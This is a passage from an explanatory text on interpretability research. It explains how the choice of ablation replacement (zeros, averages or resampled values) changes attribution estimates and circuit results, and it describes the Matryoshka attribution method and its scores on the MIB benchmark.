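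*FlyHack* (2026) measured the effect of this kind of match in a vision model whose connections follow a map of real neural wiring. It removed every connection in turn and compared the true effects with gradient estimates. When the true effects came from replacing connections with their averages, estimates based on the same replacement had a rank correlation of 0.872 with them. Estimates based on replacement with zero reached only 0.126, though both kinds still tended to rank the most important connections highly. A gradient estimate can therefore look much worse than it is if the researcher checks it against effects measured with a different replacement.

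The choice of replacement also matters more when researchers replace more of the model. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tested small circuits in a transformer by replacing components with zeros, averages or resampled values. When it replaced only the circuit, the results differed by at most seven percentage points across the three methods. When it kept the circuit and replaced everything else, the model kept 33% of its predictions with zeros, 5% with averages and 3% with resampled values. Resampled components may promote the answers to other prompts, while zeroed ones contribute nothing.

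A better replacement does not solve the problem of backups, however. When Gong and colleagues removed GPT-2's heads one at a time, their score for finding the backup heads was 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampled values and 0.753 with averages. Removing the main heads first worked far better with every replacement they tried.

### Matryoshka attribution

The choice of replacement can also change which attribution method looks best. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, introduced a method that learns a ranking of components by testing many groups of them:

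1. Start every component with the same score, and pick a random number k of components to keep.
2. Convert the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k, with larger weights for higher scores.
3. Run the model with each component's output replaced by a mixture of its own value and its value on a contrasting prompt. The weight is the share of its own value.
4. Adjust the scores so that the model favours the original answer more strongly, then repeat with a new k and another pair of prompts.

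The components the method keeps for a small k are also among those it keeps for a larger k. Unlike single removal, it measures each component's effect while others are partly replaced, so its ranking can reflect joint effects.

Arora and colleagues compared it with other methods on the MIB benchmark. They kept the top-ranked components, swapped in contrasting values for the rest, and measured how much of the gap between the right and wrong answers remained. A result can exceed 1 because removing components that oppose the right answer widens the gap. These are the averages for whole components, such as attention heads, over twelve combinations of model and task:

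| Method | Result with contrasting values |
|---|---|
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 |
| Expected Gradients | 1.31 |
| Swapping one component at a time | 1.15 |
| Gradient × input | 0.46 |

Expected Gradients, a version of integrated gradients that uses slopes at random points between the two prompts, nearly ties with AttnLRP under swapping. When Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison with zeros as the replacement, AttnLRP did much better than Expected Gradients, and gradient methods that had been strong under swapping generally did worse. Matryoshka attribution did well in both settings, but they trained it for each test with the replacement used in that test, so the results don't show that a single ranking from it works for both.

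The two replacements also set different starting points for the test. Swapping every component makes the model give the contrasting answer, so it almost never prefers the original. Setting every component to zero leaves the model with no information about either answer, so it prefers the original about half the time. Arora and colleagues therefore had to rescale one of their measures. They also checked whether the methods could find neurons that earlier research had linked to arithmetic and calendar tasks. With zeros, success varied much more from task to task than with swaps. On the months task, Matryoshka attribution ranked the known neurons highly with one training algorithm but not with another.
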